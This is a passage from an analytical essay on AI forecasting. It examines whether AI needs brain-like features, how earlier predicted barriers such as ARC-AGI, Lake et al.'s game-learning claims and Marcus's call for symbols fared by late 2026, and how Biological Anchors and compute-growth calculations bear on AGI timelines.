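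Byrnes expects so little warning because the new method would have to develop understanding from scratch, without the shortcut of imitating human writing. It would therefore look unimpressive for most of its development. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took little more.

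### Why the change might be gradual

Critics reply that new technologies usually work badly at first. An early version might need a thousand times as much computation as the brain to match top experts, and improving it would take time. One critic estimates that even in Go, going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more computation. Large companies would probably get useful results on huge clusters of chips well before anyone could do the same on a gaming card.

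Engineers could also combine the new method with existing language models. Byrnes thinks a habit of imitation would get in the way, because people who hear something they don't understand ask what it means instead of repeating it. But engineers could use human text to teach the system facts and concepts without giving it a habit of imitation, and leave later learning to the new method. Work on continual learning already combines methods in this way. Mirtaheri and colleagues got their best result by adding weight updates to context, though the improvement over context alone was small.

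Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even a real limit on language models might cause only a short delay. Companies have little reason to risk money on an unproven design while larger language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, they would try the available alternatives and give the best one their existing computing power. He expects that progress would then resume roughly where it left off and at a similar rate.

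The disagreement depends partly on how many ideas are missing. Evolution works through small changes that usually have to be useful at the time, so the brain's method probably consists of many parts that each helped an animal when they appeared. Engineers who discovered these parts one by one might see steady improvement, but people copying a finished design may not find its parts in a useful order. Inventors developed the steam engine gradually through cruder machines that worked, yet someone copying a modern engine piece by piece might get nothing to move until the last piece is in place.

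## Deployed AI: which predicted barriers have held

Long before Byrnes, other researchers predicted that AI would get stuck without specific things that people have and neural networks lack. Some of these predictions are now old enough to check against what AI systems could do in late 2026.

### Learning a new game in minutes

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) gave probably the best-known list of human abilities that they thought most neural networks lacked. They argued that people learn quickly because they build causal models, which represent what makes things happen and not just what tends to occur together. Infants already expect objects to persist and other people to have goals. People also form new concepts by combining old ones, and earlier learning makes later learning faster.

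Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After training on 924 hours of play, a deep Q-network, the kind of program in Byrnes's Breakout example, scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer managed after two hours of practice. Later versions came much closer to the professional, but one had reached only 46% of the human score after 231 hours. Two of the researchers matched the professional within 20 minutes, after watching two minutes of video. People can also switch goals at once, for example by trying to die as quickly as possible or to beat a friend by only a few points, while the network would have needed retraining.

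Lake and colleagues took no position on whether people's head start is innate or learned, but they warned that building it from scratch by gradient descent "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data are available".

The closest current test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation. A system sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal moves, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of moves a system needs on each level with the number people needed when they first played it (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

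ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the language model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark in September 2026, using test software that preserved its reasoning between moves. The model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. But the median person is a fallible standard. In *Reason to Play* (2026), which used a different set of simple video games, people solved 75% of the levels, from 49% in the hardest game to 93% in the easiest.

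A language model can therefore learn an unfamiliar game in about as few moves as people do, at least when the game is turn-based. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test quick reactions, which Frostbite requires because its ice floes keep moving.

Lake and colleagues were partly right. They wrote that people "never start completely from scratch", and neither did GPT-6 Astra, which had trained on a vast amount of text before it encountered these games. But the model got its head start mainly from gradient descent on a lot of data, the approach they doubted.

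### A barrier that lasted six months

The AI researcher François Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles new kinds of problem rather than how much it already knows. In ARC-AGI-2, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% in the 2025 competition. Commenting on those results, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI". *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that the system ran offline on hidden puzzles. A network with only 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.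 It was trained from scratch, so its score is hard to attribute to training on internet text.

ARC-AGI-3 looked like a firmer barrier when it appeared in March 2026, with a best score of 0.51%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 that attributed their scores below 1% to recurring reasoning errors. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.78%. OpenAI found this puzzling because the same model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory.

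Much of the trouble turned out to be memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one setting that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and another that condensed long histories to fit its context window. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official test setup. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels.

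Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Its score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to its weights. Part of the gain came from replaying low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and keeping the better result.

The model could already do most of the reasoning, and software around it could supply the memory. Without that software, it lost its train of thought after every move, and a person with the same problem would do badly too. Forecasters who took the spring scores to mean that language models can't handle novelty would have been wrong by September.

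### Symbols and world models

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, part of a 2022 exchange with Scott Alexander, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave an 80% chance that AI would need symbol manipulation (explicit operations on discrete symbols, as in algebra or a computer program). Alexander gave 34%. Marcus also gave a 90% chance that the field needed some paradigm shift, and less than 20% that scaling up CNNs, recurrent networks and transformers alone would lead to AGI and reliable reasoning.

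Marcus cited others with similar doubts. Judea Pearl, known for his work on the mathematics of causation, thought that current models lacked causality. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, agreed that scale alone was unlikely to be enough. LeCun has long argued that machines need world models, which predict the effects of their actions. Marcus wanted such models to be stored in a trustworthy long-term memory.

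The best players of ARC-AGI-3 do use symbols and world models. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned games into "compact symbolic world models". The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an open model, that tests guesses about a game with short runs of moves and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. The agent scored 75.56% without training any weights on the test games.

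Marcus had said he would count it as a paradigm shift if language models became one component of a larger system with a readable and writable memory for symbolic propositions. Frieder's agent fits that description fairly well, but nobody had to build a separate symbolic reasoner for it. A neural network writes the symbols, having learned to do so from human text and code. Marcus therefore seems right that capable systems would use symbols, but mostly wrong if he meant that engineers would have to build the symbolic machinery by hand.

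Hand-built symbolic systems can still help a little. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network, for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Their program, combined with the previous year's winning network, scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Frieder's system, in which a language model writes and tests the programs, scored 87.22%.

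### Mathematics and the forecasters

The predicted barrier that failed most clearly was in mathematics. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054.

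In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result that seems to solve an open problem about the equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that validating it could take several years. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certifies it as correct. Few people had predicted this kind of progress. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did so in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

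Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He had suspected a barrier, a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. Forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue were also too low.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
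| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI agents can complete longer tasks at lower success rates, and they now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

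Todd gives two reasons for the errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and many forecasters, including Todd, half expected it to slow down again. Todd had also misread low scores, which can look like a barrier shortly before they rise quickly. With steady progress, a score can take as long to go from 2% to 4% as it later takes to go from 10% to 20%. If a model's odds of solving a problem double every three months, starting from a 2% success rate, it will solve about 4% of problems after three months, 25% after a year and 84% after two years. Someone who extended the first step in a straight line would expect only 17% after two years.

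The boldest forecasters were also wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years, included checkable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised that figure to 75%. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

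### What AI still does badly

Proofs, programs and grid games need no body, so these successes are weak evidence of physical skill. In 2016 Lake and colleagues discussed a CNN that roughly matched people at judging whether a small tower of blocks would fall. It needed at least 100,000 examples and could do nothing else. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) notes that models trained on images and text still have a limited understanding of the physical world and of cause and effect. The paper describes an attempt to teach them by having them build towers in a simulator, much as children play with blocks.

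That was in February, and newer models may do better. Aw and colleagues' network also learned simple physics from children's video, so gradient descent can produce this kind of understanding. But predicting that a tower will fall is much simpler than carrying a tray through a crowded kitchen, and forecasters have much less reason to extrapolate from mathematics to work like that.

Learning on the job is another weak point. The best system in *Continual Learning Bench* achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement from experience. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared how AI agents and college students played unfamiliar games over repeated rounds. After a disappointing round, the students set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The agents were also more likely than the students to stick with a strategy that worked reasonably well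 instead of trying something else.

The best student scored higher than any AI system tested, although picking the best of a group favors people. The pattern across games is more informative. Top students did better in games that required finding a new strategy, while an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 did better in Model Auditor, a game in which agents wrote programs to infer the hidden rules and check their predictions. A difference of 33% to 22% looks more like a gap that training could close than a missing faculty.

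AI systems are also uneven in ways that people usually aren't. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that carried its reasoning forward, but 70.3% in the standard setup. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5% to 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, at 81.2%. Even a system that completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time fails too often for work that nobody checks.

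### How the claims stand

| Claim | Said to be missing | Said to prevent | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues, 2016 | Causal models, intuitive physics and psychology | Learning a new game in minutes | Overcome in turn-based games; physical understanding is still weaker |
| Pearl, as reported by Marcus, 2022 | Causality | Deeper understanding | AI finds the rules of games by experiment; the claim names no task |
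| Marcus, 2022 | Symbol manipulation | AGI and reliable reasoning | AI writes its own symbols; reliability is still uneven |
| LeCun and Marcus, 2022 | Something beyond scale, such as lasting world models | AGI | AI builds models of single games; long-term learning is weak |
| ARC Prize, 2025 | New ideas | Learning any skill as efficiently as people do | Its two hardest tests have nearly fallen; many skills remain untested |
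| Marcus on Schmidt's 2025 forecast, as reported by Todd | Not stated | Solving major open problems in mathematics soon | Wrong within about a year |

The claims about definite tasks have done worst. Those about AGI as a whole are still open, partly because they are so broad.

### Did the systems acquire what they lacked?

When a machine succeeds at a task without some property of the brain, that property was unnecessary for the task. For example, a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude, which has no neuromodulators and had no childhood. This doesn't show that Claude finds proofs the way a person does, or that a robot could learn to nurse a patient without something brain-like.

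In several of these cases, though, the machine seems to have gained the property during training. Robert Wright writes in *The God Test* (excerpted in Fortune, 2026) that many people once thought engineers would have to build the link between words and meanings into a machine. Language models developed their own way of representing meaning while learning to predict the next word. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2018 that such a system has "lots of linguistic knowledge, but it wasn't put in by people". The world models that GPT-6 Astra writes for itself are a similar case.

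A critic can therefore be right that AI lacks something it needs but wrong to conclude that powerful AI is far off. Prior knowledge and world models pass the first part of Kokotajlo's two-part test, since AI does seem to need them to learn new games quickly, but they fail the second, because engineers obtained them within a few years, largely through training. Lake and colleagues had written that future networks might learn such abilities from experience, and that their article had little bearing on AI that doesn't try to imitate people. Forecasters who cited the article as evidence of a long delay were claiming more than it did.

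The improvements came from changes in design, training and tools as well as scale. The 2015 deep Q-network was built on a CNN and learned each game from scratch. Current systems are language models with extra training in reasoning, and they use notes, programs and other tools. Their record is good evidence of what engineers can achieve with neural networks, but weaker evidence of what they would have achieved by only making the old networks larger.

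### Were the claims precise enough to fail?

Some of the claims would be hard to refute whatever neural networks could do. The full title of *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) denies that they have "human-like" compositionality, the ability to build new meanings systematically from familiar parts. A network could combine ideas very well and still not do it as people do, so a forecaster would need a specific task that networks are expected to fail.

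The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Marcus for a task that GPT-3 did badly and that a future GPT-10 would still do badly without new ideas. Marcus replied that he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a model could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. But the model had to be "just like GPT-3", only bigger. Companies have changed both the size of their models and how they train them, so no current system can settle the matter, however well it understands films.

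Chollet's approach is better because anyone can run his tests and see whether a system passes. If critics complain that a new test appears whenever systems pass an old one, ARC Prize can fairly reply that it builds each version to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so passing one was never supposed to prove that AGI had arrived.

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. The organisers think current AI can work through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so it is hard to believe that the proof needed no new ideas, but the problem had already been stated. That leaves open whether AI can find a question worth asking or develop a new subject as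 deep as linear algebra. A test with a clear pass mark would be a better guide to this than another argument about what brains have.

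## Forecasting models built on the brain, and their record

Forecasters who think brains and artificial networks are the same sort of system can use the brain to predict when AGI will arrive. They estimate how much computation human intelligence takes, work out when engineers can afford that much, and expect AGI at about that time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

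These early forecasts predicted when a computer would match the number of operations a brain performs each second. But a computer that can run a brain-sized network still needs the right weights, and finding them through training takes far more computation than using them. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much computation training would take. Her report, also known as Biological Anchors, became the best-known forecast of its time. According to Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy funds work on AI safety and wanted to know when human-level AI would arrive.

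### Biological Anchors, step by step

Cotra started with Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train a network that could transform the economy, so Cotra then made several guesses based on biology, called anchors, and weighted them by how plausible they seemed.

| Anchor | Computation it counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
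| Lifetime | What one brain performs between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks that take seconds | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks that take hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks that take months or years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
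| Evolution | What the nervous systems of all animals have performed since neurons evolved | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low.

The lifetime anchor is 10²⁴ operations, the number a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The evolution anchor is much larger. Nematode worms are so numerous that they account for nearly all of it, and Cotra could ignore every other animal.

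The three horizon anchors differ in how long the network has to act before it finds out whether it did well. A network that predicts the next word gets an answer at once, while one that manages a project may have to work for months. The cost of training is

training cost = (FLOP/s of the network) × (seconds per example) × (number of examples)

Suppose, for illustration, that a network runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs 10¹⁴ examples. Training takes 10²⁹ operations if each example lasts a second, 3.6 × 10³² if it lasts an hour and about 3 × 10³⁶ if it lasts a year.

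The other steps estimated how quickly engineers would approach these totals. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years. Better algorithms would make each operation roughly 30% more useful every year. Together these give a yearly growth in effective compute of

1.32 × 1.41 × 1.30 ≈ 2.4

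GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and on Cotra's estimates AGI would need around a trillion times as many. At 2.4-fold growth a year, that increase takes about 31 years, which gives a date of 2051. Cotra's actual model used a range of values for each anchor and limited spending and hardware, so this calculation reproduces only its central estimate. Later accounts give the model's median as 2050 or 2053.

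### Two other readings of the brain

Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, had used an estimate of the brain's computation to argue for a much later date. In a 2015 blog post, he compared the processing inside each neuron to a convolutional network rather than a single artificial neuron, and estimated that the whole brain performs at least 10²¹ FLOP/s. He thought a technological singularity, in which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow, was unlikely this century.

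Cannell, who sees the brain as a universal learning machine, assumed that ability depends on total training computation in the same way for brains and artificial networks. That total is roughly a network's size multiplied by how long it learns. In his model, the details of a network's neurons matter only through their effect on this total. He used the model to estimate a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

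GPT-4 offers a rough test of Cannell's model. Training it took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 30 times the lifetime anchor. Despite its store of facts, it couldn't do most people's jobs, so equal amounts of training computation don't produce equal ability in every area. Cannell's date of 2032 could still be right. If networks need some constant multiple of the brain's computation, AGI would come a few years after the lifetime anchor suggests, and 2032 is late enough to allow for that delay.

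### The error in algorithmic progress

By 2026, Cotra's date looked too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that in 2022 Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040. He thinks she was right about the hardest part, since AI improved mainly through more computation and more efficient use of it. Her forecasts for spending and hardware prices were also fairly close, but she made her largest error in forecasting algorithmic progress.

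Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They took six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, and counted the operations this took. EfficientNet-B0, a CNN from 2019, needed about 1/44 as many operations as AlexNet. Across the six networks, the computation needed halved about every 16 months.

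Doubling every 16 months is a yearly improvement of 2^(12/16), or 1.68-fold. Cotra reduced this to about 1.3-fold because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody had yet trained a transformative model that they could work on improving. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. However, algorithms at the frontier improved about threefold a year.

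Forecast dates depend on the logarithm of these rates. On that scale, Cotra's downward adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3 and 3, and the choice of image classifiers accounts for the other 70%. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task by 2019, with few large savings left to find. Alexander cites later research that measured about a tenfold difference in the speed of progress between easy and hard tasks. The biggest mistake in the leading brain-based forecast therefore came from data on convolutional networks rather than from its estimate of the brain.

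Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this weakness early but mentioned it only in passing. His main complaint was that the forecast merely restated an assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law ends.

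Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, made a more useful criticism. He thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for the rates of algorithmic and hardware progress. For example, a forecaster could have kept Cotra's figures for price and spending and given equal chances to algorithmic progress of 1.3-fold, 1.7-fold and 3-fold a year. Those rates would put a trillionfold increase in 2051, 2044 and 2036 respectively. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026, whereas this forecaster would have given a one-in-three chance to a date in the mid-2030s.

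### Checking the growth figures

Alexander took his growth figures from John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model. The update added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and it moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In his abstract on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson estimates that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value.

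Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Crox instead gives about 2.5-fold for Davidson's original model, close to the 2.4 that Cotra's assumptions imply, and about 12-fold for the growth measured by the research group Epoch AI. Alexander may have used the same number twice by mistake, since he also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical computation, and 3.6 multiplied by threefold algorithmic progress is about 10.7.

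The choice makes a real difference for the expected growth and very little for the measured growth.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Crox, for Davidson's original model) | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (Alexander, for Cotra and Davidson) | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold (Alexander, measured) | 11.7 | 2032 |
| 12-fold (Crox, measured) | 11.1 | 2031 |

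A second, more important discrepancy concerns Alexander's statement that Davidson's model gives 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's growth figures. When Crox changed only those figures, the date for automating the whole economy moved from about 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, he also cut the model's assumption about the computation AGI would require from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², a 5,000-fold reduction.

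Crox based the reduction on a guess that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work in AI research. He then applied Davidson's estimate of how much more computation it would take to get from there to 100%. He called this change more debatable than the first, and said the 2.5% was hard to ground in data. So about half of the correction came from better measurements of growth, and the rest from replacing a brain-based target with an extrapolation from existing AI.

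### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2021 that no estimate of this kind could work, because how much computation AI needs depends on the method, and engineers don't use evolution's method or the brain's. He also expected new methods that wouldn't fit into a steady rate of algorithmic progress. Even so, he predicted an earlier date than Cotra did. He reasoned that AGI would come before the 2050s if deep learning succeeded quickly, and that otherwise people would have decades to find something better.

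Alexander thinks this reasoning led to roughly the right date, although deep learning succeeded and the new method never appeared. He also defends the anchors, arguing that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so a forecaster who used only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would get almost the same date.

A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong argues that this cancelling is no defence. Rough estimates work when each step is nearly right. If a calculation multiplies five quantities and each is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the total error is typically about 2^√5, or 4.7-fold. But errors don't cancel this way if one of the quantities is unrelated to the answer, and the computation inside nematodes seems unrelated to how hard AI is to build. An economist whose forecast included a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a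 10% chance of alien gifts would not become credible because the two offset each other. The reply also notes that Kokotajlo, who praised Cotra's framework, replaced its anchors with his own estimate of the computation required.

The critic adds that much recent progress came from test-time compute, which means letting a model reason at length before it answers. Cotra's model tracked only training compute. Alexander considers the change a kink in one trend, too small to be the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted. Another participant agrees and says test-time compute gave about two years of progress almost free, but that the gain can't continue for long because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

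OpenAI's data support the critic on this point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, the company's models hardly improved at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Nearly all the progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. Cotra's single quantity, training computation adjusted for efficiency, therefore described those years less well than Alexander suggests.

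Yudkowsky was right that the biological anchors could not be trusted to give a date. His further claim, that a forecaster gains nothing by tracking computation, has held up less well. The forecasts people now take most seriously come from models that kept Cotra's growth calculation and dropped the biological anchors.

### Turning a difference into a delay

The same growth calculation can answer a narrower question, which is how much a given difference between brains and networks should delay AGI. Suppose the brain's design lets it reach some ability with a kth of the training computation that a network needs, and effective compute grows g-fold a year. A forecast that ignored the difference would then be too early by

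delay = log k / log g

| Yearly growth | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 15.1 years |
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 years | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1.0 years | 2.9 years | 5.8 years |

Dettmers's estimate of the brain's compute is a million times Carlsmith's, but the longest delay in that column is 15 years. For a millionfold gap to last from 2026 to 2100, effective compute could grow by no more than about 20% a year. Comparing each neuron to a convolutional network therefore supports a forecast of "not this century" only if progress in chips, spending and algorithms also slows that much.

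If Hinton is right that backpropagation is the better learning rule, k could also be less than one. At 10.7-fold annual growth, a network that needed only a hundredth of the brain's computation would reach the same ability 1.9 years earlier than one that needed as much as the brain.

These short delays depend on k being a ratio of the computation used in training. Physiologists instead estimate the computation needed to run a brain. If a network has to be 1,000 times larger to match a brain, engineers would normally train it on more data as well. If the data grows in proportion to size, training takes a million times as much computation, and the delay at 10.7-fold growth is 5.8 years instead of 2.9. The lifetime anchor fixes the amount of experience at one childhood, so the 2.9-year delay applies there.

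More computation also has to be able to make up for whatever the network lacks. No value of k describes a shortage of data that more computation can't make up for, such as having only the few large decisions in a chief executive's career to learn from.

### Will growth stay constant?

The assumption most likely to fail is that the growth rate g stays constant, and it could rise or fall. Engineers would need the extra computation only after reaching the level that would have been enough without the difference, so the relevant growth rate is the one at that time, not the one in 2026. Crox expected physical computation to grow more slowly after about 2030, because data centres for the next generation of models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If physical computation stopped growing while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a thousandfold gap would take 6.3 years to close.

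A threefold yearly improvement in algorithms is fairly well supported for recent years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares an estimate from Epoch AI, one from a study by Gundlach and colleagues, and a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They imply that the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold to 4-fold improvement a year.

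But algorithmic progress may not continue at that pace if computing power stops growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a design that activates only part of a network for each input saves 10% of the computation on a run of 10²⁰ operations, but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Some apparent algorithmic progress therefore comes from greater scale, and that part would shrink if scale stopped growing. Davidson guesses that the effect is small under AI companies' measures of progress, and asks the companies to publish data that would settle the question.

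Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that AI progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of ability by April. In November, Pachocki (2026) published the most dramatic figure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

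*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed this record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is in natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year at the old pace and rises by about 17% a year at the new one.

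Putting the factor of seven straight into the formula would be a mistake. If the logarithm of g had become seven times as large, growth would have risen from 10.7-fold a year to 16-million-fold, and a thousandfold gap would close in five months. OpenAI's earlier pace was also unusually slow, as Mowshowitz's comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 shows.

That slow period may explain most of the jump. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If so, the average over the whole period is a fairer measure. The loss fell by about 0.07 in the three and a quarter years before February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. The combined drop averages 0.047 a year over the four years,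 roughly twice the old pace.

Measurement problems may also have affected the numbers. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces during this period, and that the test set was small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI, suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan adds that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

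METR's other investigation is probably a better guide, because it looked at what the models can do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up.

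Doubling the pace doubles the logarithm of g, which halves every delay in the table. A thousandfold advantage for the brain would then delay AGI by about a year and a half at the fastest rate. At the 2.5-fold growth rate in Davidson's original model, the same advantage would delay it by seven and a half years. This wide range comes entirely from uncertainty about growth, so experiments on neurons could not narrow it.

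### When AI needs a new method

Some differences can't be expressed as a multiple of computation. If Byrnes is right that language models can't build new fields of knowledge however large they get, AGI will require a new method that can. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander estimates how long finding one will take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more.

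The rule follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between the last advance and the next. If T years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next comes within t years is

t / (T + t)

The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years ago, so the chance of another advance as important is 9/18, or 50%, within nine years and 3/12, or 25%, within three. In general, if the last advance came T years ago, the chance of another reaches 25% after T/3 years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, 16 years ago, so the chance of another advance of that size reaches 25% in a little over five years. By this estimate, people who think AI needs a new paradigm should still take seriously the chance of AGI by the early 2030s.

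The rule also gives long waits a high probability, which Alexander mentions less. With T = 9, the next advance has a 25% chance of taking more than 27 years and a 10% chance of taking more than 81. A forecaster who becomes convinced that a new method is necessary should therefore widen their forecast as well as move it later.

The answer depends heavily on which past advance is comparable. LeCun expects the first AGI to use deep learning without being a language model, which makes the transformer a fair comparison. Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else, so the right precedent could be deep learning or something older. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multilayer perceptron, an early network with more than one layer, which he dates to 1967. If that is the starting point, T is 59 and the 25% point is almost 20 years away. Lindy's law provides no way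 to choose between these comparisons, so the forecast depends mostly on a judgement about how big the missing idea is.

In 1976, nine years after the multilayer perceptron, the rule would have given a 50% chance of another such advance by 1985. By Alexander's dates, the next one came in 2010. The rule implied a 21% chance of a wait that long, so one miss doesn't refute it, but a handful of landmarks is also too few to provide much support for it.

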